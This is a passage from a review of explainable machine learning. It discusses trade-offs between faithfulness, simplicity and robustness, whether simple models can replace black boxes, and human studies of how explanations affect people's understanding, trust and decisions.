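The definition of robustness also favoured POE. In the main experiments, every pair of inputs counted as equally similar, so the most robust explanation was one that stayed the same for all inputs. SmoothGrad averages only over nearby points and was not designed to do this. It might have done better under a definition that compared only nearby inputs.

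In the image experiments, which used a more natural measure of similarity, the researchers could make POE's explanations more robust, smoother or both, while changing δ in SmoothGrad affected only robustness. This helps when a user complains that an explanation is "noisy", since the complaint could refer to either property. POE was also faster on small inputs, taking almost no time compared with 33 seconds for AGG and 41 for MOFAE, but it slows down when it has to solve a quadratic program, and its developers list large problems as a limitation. None of these experiments asked people to use the explanations.

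### What does a weighted sum assume?

A weighted sum adds quantities that may have different units, so changing the units can change the explanation. In the example with gradients 3 and 1, the penalty removed the weaker feature. Suppose the output is a price in thousands of euros. If we express it in hundreds instead, the gradients become 30 and 10, and the same penalty gives an explanation of 29 and 9, which includes both features although the model is the same. Dividing each loss by a typical value would solve this problem, but somebody would have to decide what is typical.

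The effect of a weight can also depend on the number of inputs, so a weight that worked well in one application can't simply be reused in another. At λ = 0.5, the difference between the explanations of two inputs fell by half. With 100 inputs and a robustness loss that sums over every pair, the same λ shrinks the differences to about a fiftieth of their original size.

Even with sensible units, the user has to know which weights suit the task. The choice matters because, for the sum of cubes, POE's explanations at weights of 0.1 and 0.9 agreed on the most important feature only about 78% of the time. Subhash and colleagues cite a proposal to report the whole curve from the most faithful explanation to the simplest. Before choosing, readers could then see how much faithfulness they would lose for each gain in simplicity, much as they could in the tables above.

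Finally, some good compromises may be impossible to reach with any weights. In the example of two features that were useful mainly in combination, no penalty per feature made a one-feature explanation the best choice. Such gaps can't occur when all the losses are convex, which roughly means that the loss of a mixture of two explanations is never worse than the same mixture of their losses. The squared and absolute-value losses in POE are convex, while a count of features isn't. Because POE uses absolute values, it can reach every compromise between its own losses, but as we saw, it then understates the features it keeps.

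### Could a simple model avoid the trade-off?

Rudin and colleagues, who prefer readable models to post-hoc explanations, would question the need to trade faithfulness for simplicity or stability, since the trade is unnecessary if a readable model predicts as well as a complicated one.

Rudin gave a reason to expect such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Researchers call the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best the Rashomon set. Rudin argued that if this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can read.

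*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) turned this into theorems that hold under stated assumptions, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sketches the reasoning. Suppose every complicated model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their outputs differ by at most some small amount. Suppose also that, for at least one complicated model, every model that close to it is accurate enough to be in the Rashomon set. Then the simple model close to that complicated model must be in the set too.

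The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, which is most plausible when the data are noisy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) uses the example of predicting whether someone will commit a crime within two years of leaving prison. The answer depends partly on later events, such as whether the person finds a job, so even the best model will often be wrong. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, a test on 1,000 people measures it only to within about three percentage points. Many models will have accuracies within that range, and the fine detail in a complicated one may reflect chance.

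Noise also affects which models developers consider. Complicated models fit the noise in the data and then predict badly on new cases, so developers with noisy data have a reason to use simpler classes of models. The paper argues that as a class becomes richer, the number of poor models in it grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones, so good models make up a larger share of the simple classes.

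The case is weaker when the data contain little noise. According to the 2025 paper, the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in such data. The earlier task of reciting 1,000 fixed random digits is an extreme example, since any model too simple to contain all the digits will get some of them wrong. This agrees with Suzuki and Wang's inequality, which allows short explanations of outcomes, such as reoffending, that no model can predict well.

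Rudin and colleagues suggest that developers check which kind of problem they have by training several very different types of model, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, on the same data. If the models all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. This is only a rule of thumb. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the link between a large Rashomon effect and simple, accurate models as a correlation, and says that researchers have proved a link between noise and the Rashomon effect in specific cases. The search can be very slow, because finding the best sparse model is computationally hard.

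Rudin and colleagues make a more limited claim for images, reporting that some neural networks stayed just as accurate when researchers constrained them to base predictions on comparisons between cases or to represent different concepts separately. People can see more of how such a network reaches its predictions than they can with an ordinary one, but it is still a deep network that nobody could read in full.

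Developers can also make a network easier to explain without making it simple. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* replaced the sharp corners in a network's internal functions with smooth curves before training. On a small set of photographs, the complexity of plain gradients, measured by their amount of fine detail, fell from 0.390 to 0.202. Applying SmoothGrad to the ordinary network lowered it only to 0.286 and left a faithfulness gap of 0.104.

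That gap is just the difference between 0.390 and 0.286. The paper uses the change in complexity as a stand-in for lost faithfulness, so a method that smooths the gradients must lose exactly as much on one measure as it gains on the other. By this definition, plain gradients can't have a gap in any network. The better evidence for smoother networks is that their plain gradients were simpler. However, the researchers stopped training once the networks reached a set accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a smooth network can match the best ordinary one.

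The argument for simple models is most convincing when a developer is still choosing what to build and the data are noisy records about people, as in lending, medicine and criminal justice, where explanations also matter a great deal. But "simple" in the theorems means something like a polynomial of lower degree, which may still be hard to read. Rudin also pointed out in 2018 that two models in the Rashomon set can disagree about individuals. If a lender replaces its complicated model with an equally accurate simple one, some applicants who would have got a loan will be refused, and others will get one instead.

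A new model also can't explain decisions that the old one made. An applicant refused last month, or a regulator investigating that refusal, needs to know how the lender's old model worked. If that model is too complicated to read, any explanation of it will still have to balance faithfulness against simplicity and stability.

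## Which properties help people with which task?

The right balance of properties depends on what the reader has to do with the explanation. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who need to understand the same loan model. An applicant whom the model refused wants to know what to change before applying again, while a compliance officer at the bank has to find out whether the model used a forbidden feature, such as gender.

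An explanation that lists only income and debt may suit the applicant, who can change both. The officer, like the regulator described earlier, also needs to see any weight the model gives gender, however small. The officer has to judge this particular decision, so a general assurance that the model rarely uses gender wouldn't be enough.

The two readers also ask about different cases. The applicant has a future application in mind, perhaps with a much higher income, so weights that hold only very close to her present application could mislead her. The officer cares only about the application the model has already decided. This suggests that the officer needs an explanation that is faithful down to the smallest weight, while the applicant needs a short one that stays true over a wider range of applications. Nofshin and colleagues tested such matches between properties and tasks, first on simulated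 readers and then on real ones.

### Building a simulated reader

All the explanations in the study were lists of weights. One kind was as faithful as possible, meaning its weights reproduced the model's output at and around the case in question. The other three were as faithful as possible within a restriction. Sparse explanations had only two non-zero weights, robust explanations had the same weights for every case, and the fourth kind was both sparse and robust.

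The researchers invented three functions to play the part of the model, so that these explanations would differ:

- One feature at a time: a single feature settles each case, but which feature it is varies. A bank's model might go by credit score for some applicants and by savings for others.
- Trend with oscillations: each feature x adds a steady trend plus a small, rapid wave, 5 sin(20x).
- Switching weights: the model has ten features and four different sets of weights, and the value of the first feature determines which set applies. Some of the weights are as small as 0.05.

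There were also three tasks: forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and deciding whether the model had used a particular forbidden feature.

The simulated reader was a small decision tree, which asked at most two yes-or-no questions before answering. It learned each task from ten solved examples, about as many as a person could study in one sitting. For forward simulation, a program did the arithmetic, multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. One version of the reader received the full total. Another received a total based on only the two largest weights, to represent someone with little time or patience. (Other teams use language models as simulated readers.)

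The kind of explanation made a difference in ten of the 18 combinations of task, function and reader. Faithful explanations were best for finding the forbidden feature, and robust ones were best for counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, the reader with the full total did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, while the reader limited to two weights did better with sparse ones.

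### What real readers did

Nofshin and colleagues repeated four of these conditions with people. They used the imaginary aliens from earlier experiments. For example, a participant might have to decide whether a doctor had used an alien's "glow" in a diagnosis. The researchers presented the weights as advice from an "alien researcher" and did not mention AI. To imitate readers with limited capacity, they put some participants under time pressure by suggesting about 13 seconds per alien.

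Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each was assigned one task and one kind of explanation, which left 7 to 13 people in each group. They studied ten solved examples and then answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best for the simulated reader | All real readers | Top-scoring half of real readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
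| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse | Robust beat the other three |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust | Faithful beat both robust kinds |
| Forward simulation, time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences | Sparse beat faithful |

The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven were statistically significant among all real readers and 13 among the top half, and none was reversed. The paper gives p-values but no standardised effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much any property helped.

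Scores in one condition formed two clusters, one near 30 out of 30 and the other near 15, the score expected from guessing. The researchers took this to mean that some people had worked out how to use the explanation and others hadn't, so they analysed the top half separately. But selecting the best scorers makes chance differences look more reliable. If two explanations were equally good and ten people used each, the best five in the first group would all outscore the best five in the second about once in 62 experiments. With two groups of five not selected by score, this would happen only once in 252. The result for time pressure depends entirely on this analysis, so the evidence from people that sparsity matters more to a hurried reader is weak.

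Some people wrote that they gave up on the explanation and tried to work out the rule from the ten examples. One person who had sparse explanations for the forbidden-feature task doubted the researcher's advice because it put glow at 0 "even in the non-compliant examples". In counterfactual simulation, several people with robust explanations did well while ignoring them. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that advice that never changed was easier to ignore, so people could study the measurements instead. If so, robustness sometimes helped for a reason unrelated to the explanation's content.

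### How much the invented functions decided in advance

In the forbidden-feature task, the sparse explanations kept only the two largest weights, so they gave glow a weight of 0 even when the model had used it slightly. The robust explanations were the same for every alien, so they couldn't be used to tell one diagnosis from another. Only the faithful explanations showed whether the model had used glow. People learned to look for this, and they did better than the decision tree because they checked whether the weight was exactly zero, while the tree used a higher cut-off.

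The result for counterfactual simulation depends on how far the inputs moved. In one question, a measurement fell by 15. Each feature's trend had a weight of 20, −20, 1 or −1, so a change of 15 moves the output by at least 15 along the trend, while the wave can change it by at most 10. The sign of the trend therefore always gives the right answer, and the robust explanation for this function consisted of the trend's true weights.

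The trend can mislead readers about small changes, as it did with the rippled function described earlier. If a feature contributes 5 sin(20x) − 20x, for example, raising x from 0 to 0.01 increases the output by about 0.8, although the trend is downward. So the finding that robustness helps counterfactual simulation could equally be described as a finding that readers who ask about large changes need an explanation that is faithful over a wide range. Such an explanation suits the loan applicant, whose income may have to rise a lot, but only if the model has a steady trend for the explanation to capture.

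The sparsity comparison is also narrower than it sounds. On the one-feature-at-a-time function, a sparse explanation was already faithful. To make the "faithful" explanations longer, the researchers replaced weights of zero with 0.6 or −0.6 in a way that kept the predictions about as accurate. Readers of the sparse version therefore lost no faithfulness. The experiment could show that padding slows people down, but not how much faithfulness a hurried reader should give up for a shorter explanation.

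The choice of questions limits the results further. The team picked 30 questions: ten that the simulated reader had answered correctly with the explanation predicted to be best, ten that it had got wrong with that explanation, and ten where the kind of explanation had made no difference. This was a sensible way to test the simulation with few people, but the scores don't measure how people would do on a typical run of cases. Nofshin and colleagues present the study as demonstrating an efficient way to find promising explanations, and it supports that better than it supports a general rule about which property suits which task.

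### What could an explanation be worth?

Even the best explanation in a comparison may not be worth showing, if the decision is easy without it or nearly impossible with it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to work this out before testing any explanation on people. Someone first defines the decision: what the decision-maker can do, what might be true, how likely each possibility is, and the payoff for each combination. The next step is to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do, one who knows all the probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of a piece of information is then

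> best expected payoff with the information − best expected payoff without it

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores 0.5 either way. As an illustration, suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this rate would score 0.4 on average by ordering a biopsy for everyone and 0.5 by ordering none, so the best possible average is 0.5.

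Now suppose the doctor also has a scan. Half the scans show a shadow, and 70% of the patients with a shadow have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. The doctor does best by ordering a biopsy only when there is a shadow. This scores an average of 0.7 for patients with a shadow and 0.5 for the rest, which is 0.6 overall. The scan therefore adds 0.1 to the doctor's average, and no explanation of a model that reads the scan can raise that average above 0.6.

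An ideal doctor who already has the scan gains nothing from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed from the case and the model's output. A heat map laid over the scan, for instance, can't contain anything about the patient that isn't in the scan.

The proof assumes that the case and the output completely determine the explanation. This is reasonable when the decision is about a patient and the model is fixed, but less so for the compliance officer, who wants to learn about the model itself. Two loan models could refuse the same applicant, one because of her gender and the other because of her debts. Even an ideal reader couldn't tell which model had made the decision from the application and the refusal alone, but could with a faithful explanation.

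### Helping people who aren't ideal

If an explanation can't add information about the patient, it can help the doctor only by making up for some failing. Guo and colleagues describe two such failings.

First, people may misread the evidence. If the doctor in the example misses a fifth of the shadows and sees shadows in a fifth of the clear scans, her average payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.54. A heat map that draws her eye to the right place every time would restore the lost 0.06. People may also find it easier to learn how an explanation relates to the disease than to learn how thousands of pixels do.

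The second is choosing badly despite having the right beliefs, perhaps from lack of time. A doctor who reads every scan correctly but takes the wrong action a quarter of the time averages 0.525. An explanation might help such a doctor judge when the model is likely to be right and follow its recommendation in those cases. If the doctor then took the wrong action only a tenth of the time, the average would rise to 0.57.

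Someone who knows nothing about the disease, the scans or the model's record has no grounds for judging either the prediction or the explanation, and would gain more from being told how often the model is right.

Researchers measure what an explanation achieves in practice by giving it to some people at random and comparing their average payoff with that of the others. They can also calculate the room for improvement beforehand, from how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she knew only what people had decided without the explanation. For the doctor who misreads scans, the possible gain is the same 0.06.

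Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, leaving much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by about 8. But highlighting words at random raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people's own decisions already reflected, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

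The researchers say their method would have predicted the second result, but they made the calculation after the experiment. The ideal score is also an estimate. Every review is different, so a program that looked up past cases would appear to get every answer right. To avoid this, the researchers group similar reviews and work out the best decision for each group. A better way of grouping them could raise the ideal score.

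### When another feature stands in for gender

Unlike people in the alien experiment, a compliance officer may not know which feature to look for, because a model can discriminate without using gender at all. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. Some people saw profiles that listed the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down applicants who had gone to women's colleges.

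An explanation showing how much each feature contributed helped people notice the model's bias when the feature was gender, but not when it was university. In both versions, people who had the explanations agreed more with the biased predictions, so their own decisions became less fair. When the profiles listed universities, telling people about the model's bias and which universities were linked to women made them more aware of the unfairness, and they predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants.

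The link between a college and gender is a fact about the world, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model needn't include it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as other features that can carry the same information as a protected one. It also describes cases where features reveal a person's group only in combination, which an officer could easily miss when reading the weights one by one. The alien study therefore shows that faithful explanations help people check whether a model used a named feature, but to check for discrimination, an officer also needs data about the applicants.

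### What readers prefer

The explanations people choose for themselves also differ between tasks. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave each of 698 people one of six stories in which an AI system had made a decision about them, such as refusing a loan, warning of a heart condition or recommending films. Each person ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, and rated it highest for trust, usefulness and ease of understanding, but they found it relatively hard to pick out what was important in it.

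In the loan story, people instead preferred a counterfactual (with a job and an income above 40,000, the applicant would have got the loan) and a comparison with a customer who had been approved. We would expect this of an applicant who wants to know what to change. But the complete explanation for the same refusal mentioned that the applicant was a single woman, the detail a compliance officer would most want to see, and the counterfactual left it out.

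Ahn and colleagues also looked for differences between people. More educated participants found complete explanations easier to understand. Men were more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers, and people who described themselves this way tended to be more motivated to look into the decision. These links were weak, with standardised coefficients below 0.2. The differences were clearer in participants' comments, where some wanted to be compared with people like themselves and others disliked any comparison with other people.

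In a 1993 report by Kononenko, medical experts rejected rules from decision trees as too short and preferred a method that gave a weight to every attribute of the patient. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites this report and presents its own study, in which 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements about rules in four subject areas. The participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they slightly preferred longer ones.

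This is consistent with the experiments in which longer rules slowed people down, because Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility, meaning how readily someone accepts a rule as an explanation, which they distinguish from the ability to apply it correctly. They connect their results with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a description more probable when details are added to it. A doctor may have good reason to distrust a diagnosis based on two symptoms when she has recorded 20. But extra conditions could also make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

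In Ahn and colleagues' study, 135 people explained their preferences by pointing to particular features. Some of them favoured an explanation because it named what they already believed to be the cause. One wrote of being unemployed, "There is no other reason that matters". A method that maximised such ratings would learn to produce the explanations people already expected.

### Who should choose?

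The developer of a loan model may want customers to accept its decisions, the loan officer who uses it may want to work quickly without making mistakes, and the applicant wants a loan or grounds for an appeal. The bank can partly avoid compromising between these goals by producing several explanations of the same decision. For example, it can send the applicant a counterfactual and give the compliance officer all the model's weights.

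Choosing what to optimise is harder when the person who pays for an explanation benefits if the reader simply believes it. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) set out a design process in which developers state their goals, such as simplicity, trustworthiness or persuasiveness. They tried the process on a tool that labels product reviews as real or fake. They interviewed ten people about what makes a review suspicious, then gave the resulting list of clues to a language model and asked it for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" of each label. In a study with 166 people, these explanations had advantages over highlighted words in understandability, trust and persuasiveness.

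The prompts included the review and the clues, but no record of how a trained classifier had reached its verdict, so an explanation could match what shoppers expect and still misdescribe the classifier. Such an explanation might satisfy a shop that wanted customers to accept its labels, but an honest reviewer whose post the shop had marked as fake would have no reliable account of the decision to use in an appeal. Naveed and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's goal openly, which at least lets outsiders see whose interests it serves.

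Decision theory makes the conflict precise because someone has to supply the payoffs. In the biopsy example, skipping the procedure had a payoff of 0.5 and the scan was worth 0.1. A patient who dreads biopsies might value skipping one at 0.75. He would then refuse a biopsy even if the scan showed a shadow, since the biopsy's payoff would be only 0.7, so neither the scan nor an explanation of it could improve his decision. The hospital and the patient can therefore disagree about whether the explanation has any value even when they agree on every probability.

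When the payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a range of payoffs and reporting the lowest result. In this example the lowest result is zero, because some people would refuse the biopsy whatever the scan showed. The range is more useful for comparing explanations. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another under every set of payoffs, an ideal decision-maker would never do worse with it, so we don't need to settle whose payoffs count.

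Letting the affected person choose what to optimise isn't enough by itself. An applicant who asks for the easiest way to get a loan will probably get an explanation that leaves out her gender, and she can't ask about a bias she has no reason to suspect. The credit rules described earlier address part of this problem by requiring lenders to state the reasons they actually used, whatever they or the applicant would prefer. Regulators could reasonably set the minimum faithfulness and specify which features an auditor must always be able to see, while readers choose the length and form of their own explanations within those limits. Developers would still do the optimising, but they wouldn't be the only ones deciding what counts as success.

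Readers would then need evidence about which form helps people like them, and little exists so far. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) reports that individual differences affect how well explanations work, but that few studies have built and tested personalised explanations.

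## Can human understanding be measured well enough to optimise it directly?

A designer who doesn't know which properties help readers could test many models on people and keep the one they handle best. Lage and colleagues tried this in 2018. Their objective includes a prior that favours models people find easy to use, and they estimated that prior by timing readers.

### Timing readers during the search

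In each test, people see a decision tree and the details of one case, and work out what the tree will predict. The score for that case is a maximum time minus the average time people take. With a maximum of 60 seconds, for example, a case that takes 20 seconds scores 40. A tree's prior is proportional to its average score over a sample of cases. The other half of the objective treats all trees above an accuracy threshold as about equally good, so the choice between them depends on how quickly people can work out their predictions.

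Every extra tree means another round of testing, so the team first built a pool of accurate trees by computer. One dataset described 8,000 mushrooms to be classified as edible or poisonous. Another held 20,000 census records for predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The team trained 500 trees for each, requiring 95% accuracy on mushrooms and 80% on the census.

A Gaussian process, as in POE, then estimated the reading times of untested trees from those of tested trees that rely on similar features. The method next tested the tree with the lowest value of estimated time minus uncertainty. Suppose it estimated 20 seconds for one tree, give or take 2, and 22 seconds for another, give or take 6. It would test the second, because that tree could take only 16 seconds, compared with 18 for the first.

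Before involving readers, the team tested whether an ordinary proxy would be good enough. They compared four: the number of nodes in the tree, the number of features it uses, the average number of questions needed to reach an answer, and the average number of different features in those questions. For each pair, they assumed that one proxy was what readers really needed and optimised the other. The tree that was best by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another. Calculating the right proxy on a few cases could lead to better trees than calculating the wrong one accurately.

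This is the main argument for measuring people, since a rough measurement of understanding can be more useful than an exact measurement of something else. But the only noise in these simulations came from using few cases, and real readers add more because they differ from one another.

The readers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each of ten trees, which the method chose one after another. Their average answer times fell during the search and ended close to those for the trees that scored best on the usual proxies. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one with few features for the census data. The method did not use the proxies to find these trees. Because the results differed, a designer who had picked one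 proxy in advance might have picked one that suited only one of the datasets.

With so few readers, the differences in time were not statistically significant. Practice could also have made the later trees seem easier. To check, the team gave one person the same quiz ten times. That person became only about 2 seconds faster, which suggests that practice had little effect, though a test on one person is weak evidence.

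### Why the crowd-worker pilot failed

The team had hoped to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths. The standard errors were 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the pilot could easily have missed a real difference of several seconds.

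These figures imply that individual readers' times had a standard deviation of about 15 seconds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a 5-second difference between two trees would take about 130 people per tree. Testing ten trees would take 1,300 people and cost $2,600 at the $2 per person that the team paid. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run would cost about $1,000 even with groups as small as those in the pilot, and they gave up on the idea.

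The variance was so high partly because each crowd worker saw only one tree. The method chooses each tree after seeing the results for the last, and it would have been hard to bring the same workers back each time. The students and researchers read every tree, so a habitually slow reader raised all the averages equally and affected the comparison much less. But the trees that people who work on machine learning find easy may not be easy for a loan applicant. Lage and colleagues recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model, who are also likely to be more patient.

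### What reading time leaves out

The score depends on how fast people answer, whether or not they are right, so a tree that people misread quickly could get the best score. Accuracy stayed above 85% in this experiment, so errors were probably not a serious problem.

In the version for neural networks, a network can score highly on inputs for which readers get no explanation. Nobody can read the network itself, so readers would get a small tree that imitates it near one input, much as LIME fits a weighted sum. But if more than three-quarters of the sampled inputs nearby get the same label, the method doesn't fit a tree and gives that input the maximum score, as if reading took no time. The team tried this version only with simulated readers.

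The meaning of a fast answer also depends on the instructions. In the decision-set experiments described earlier, people who had to put accuracy first mostly responded to harder rules by taking longer.

Counting correct predictions avoids some of these problems. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people predicted what models would output, both for a given input and after a small change to it. The more operations the calculation required, the less accurate they were. Prediction tests can also detect differences that readers don't notice. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) compared logistic models, which pass a weighted sum through a curve, with a linearised alternative. People were far better at predicting how much the linearised model's output would change, yet most said neither model was easier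 to use.

A prediction test covers only the cases researchers choose. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) points out that such tests generally don't show people everything about a model at once. A more basic question is whether someone who can predict a model's output can use the model well.

### Predicting a model well and correcting it badly

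*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this question, in which 3,800 online participants priced New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in the simplest version was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers made the rounded predictions match on nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

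The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Following it more closely would have made their prices more accurate.

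The team also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula valued it at about $1.5 million, which was too high because the model ignored how odd the combination was. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply a gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. This effect is small, but it is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

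The result was the same when 750 new people priced the same apartments with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, then revised their prices. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. And people who had just predicted the model's price correctly may have stuck too closely to that figure, in which case the test of understanding had made their later decision worse. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the prediction question. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. When a message pointed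 out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. This makes distraction the more likely explanation, though the earlier results may have had both causes.

Prediction accuracy is still a sensible objective when the reader has to apply a rule by hand, as a field worker might. It was also lowest for one bad design, the visible eight-feature formula. That design contained the most information, but in the first two experiments the people who saw it also gave the least accurate prices of anyone with a model. The experiments tested only lay people on one task. An estate agent might notice the extra bathrooms with or without a formula.

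### What people liked and what helped them

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction tests and ratings with performance on a real decision. People looked at 24 photographs of meals, each with an AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time. The explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

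In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them also saw the AI's answer and its explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the food: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
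| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The people who judged the food preferred the ingredient list, trusted it more and found it more helpful, but they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they used it. Preferences also reversed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

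The accuracy figures conflict less than the paper's title suggests. People predicted the AI equally well with either explanation, and their overall accuracy in judging the food didn't differ significantly. The prediction task missed a difference that appeared when the AI was wrong, which happened three times per person with each kind of explanation. Because the study compared only two kinds of explanation, it shows that a prediction task can mislead, but not how often.

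The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while they judged the food. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so asking readers to think aloud may change how they read.

### Trust, self-rated understanding and workload

Many researchers measure explanations by asking people about them. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found that 60 of the 90 studies it reviewed measured trust mainly with questionnaires. People's answers can be inconsistent even within one session. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks because their answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust differed by at least 2 points out of 10.

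The study tested preference separately from what it calls effectiveness. Its agents, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, choose actions based on their beliefs and goals. A full explanation gives all the reasons for an action, while a contrastive one gives only the reasons for choosing it over a particular alternative. In an example about fetching coffee, the agent gives six reasons when asked why it used its own staff card, and two when asked why it didn't borrow a colleague's.

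One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation in six situations. They preferred the contrastive one in two, the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. Yet the group that saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more, with median scores on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone.

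In the two situations where people preferred the full explanation, those who had received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received none. Winikoff suggests that an explanation may reduce confidence if it is too long or complex. So the explanation people prefer when they compare explanations isn't always the one that makes them more confident when they see it alone.

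"Effectiveness" here means trust, self-rated understanding and belief that the system acted correctly. Participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do or decide whether to overrule it. Winikoff counts the extra trust as a benefit because the systems were trustworthy. The same rise in trust would have been harmful if the robot had been faulty, but the questionnaire scores would have been the same.

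Feeling that you understand a model is also different from understanding it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who scored higher on a test of how the model used its features made better decisions with it. But higher self-rated understanding and trust partly explained why people with explanations relied on the system too much. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) describes earlier work in which people's ratings of how explainable a system was correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy.

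Confidence has similar problems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.33 with no supporting information to 3.92 with data and a written explanation, while accuracy didn't change significantly. Confidence also rose on wrong predictions. Most of the increase seems to have come from the data, since adding the written explanation made no significant difference.

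Explanations don't always have this effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that they changed neither confidence nor self-rated reliance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, but their confidence and the number of suggestions they accepted stayed about the same. Three participants had not noticed the explanations.

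A designer can't correct for overconfidence with one fixed adjustment. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out an AI agent's goal from several kinds of explanation. More confident people were more often right with one kind and more often wrong with another.

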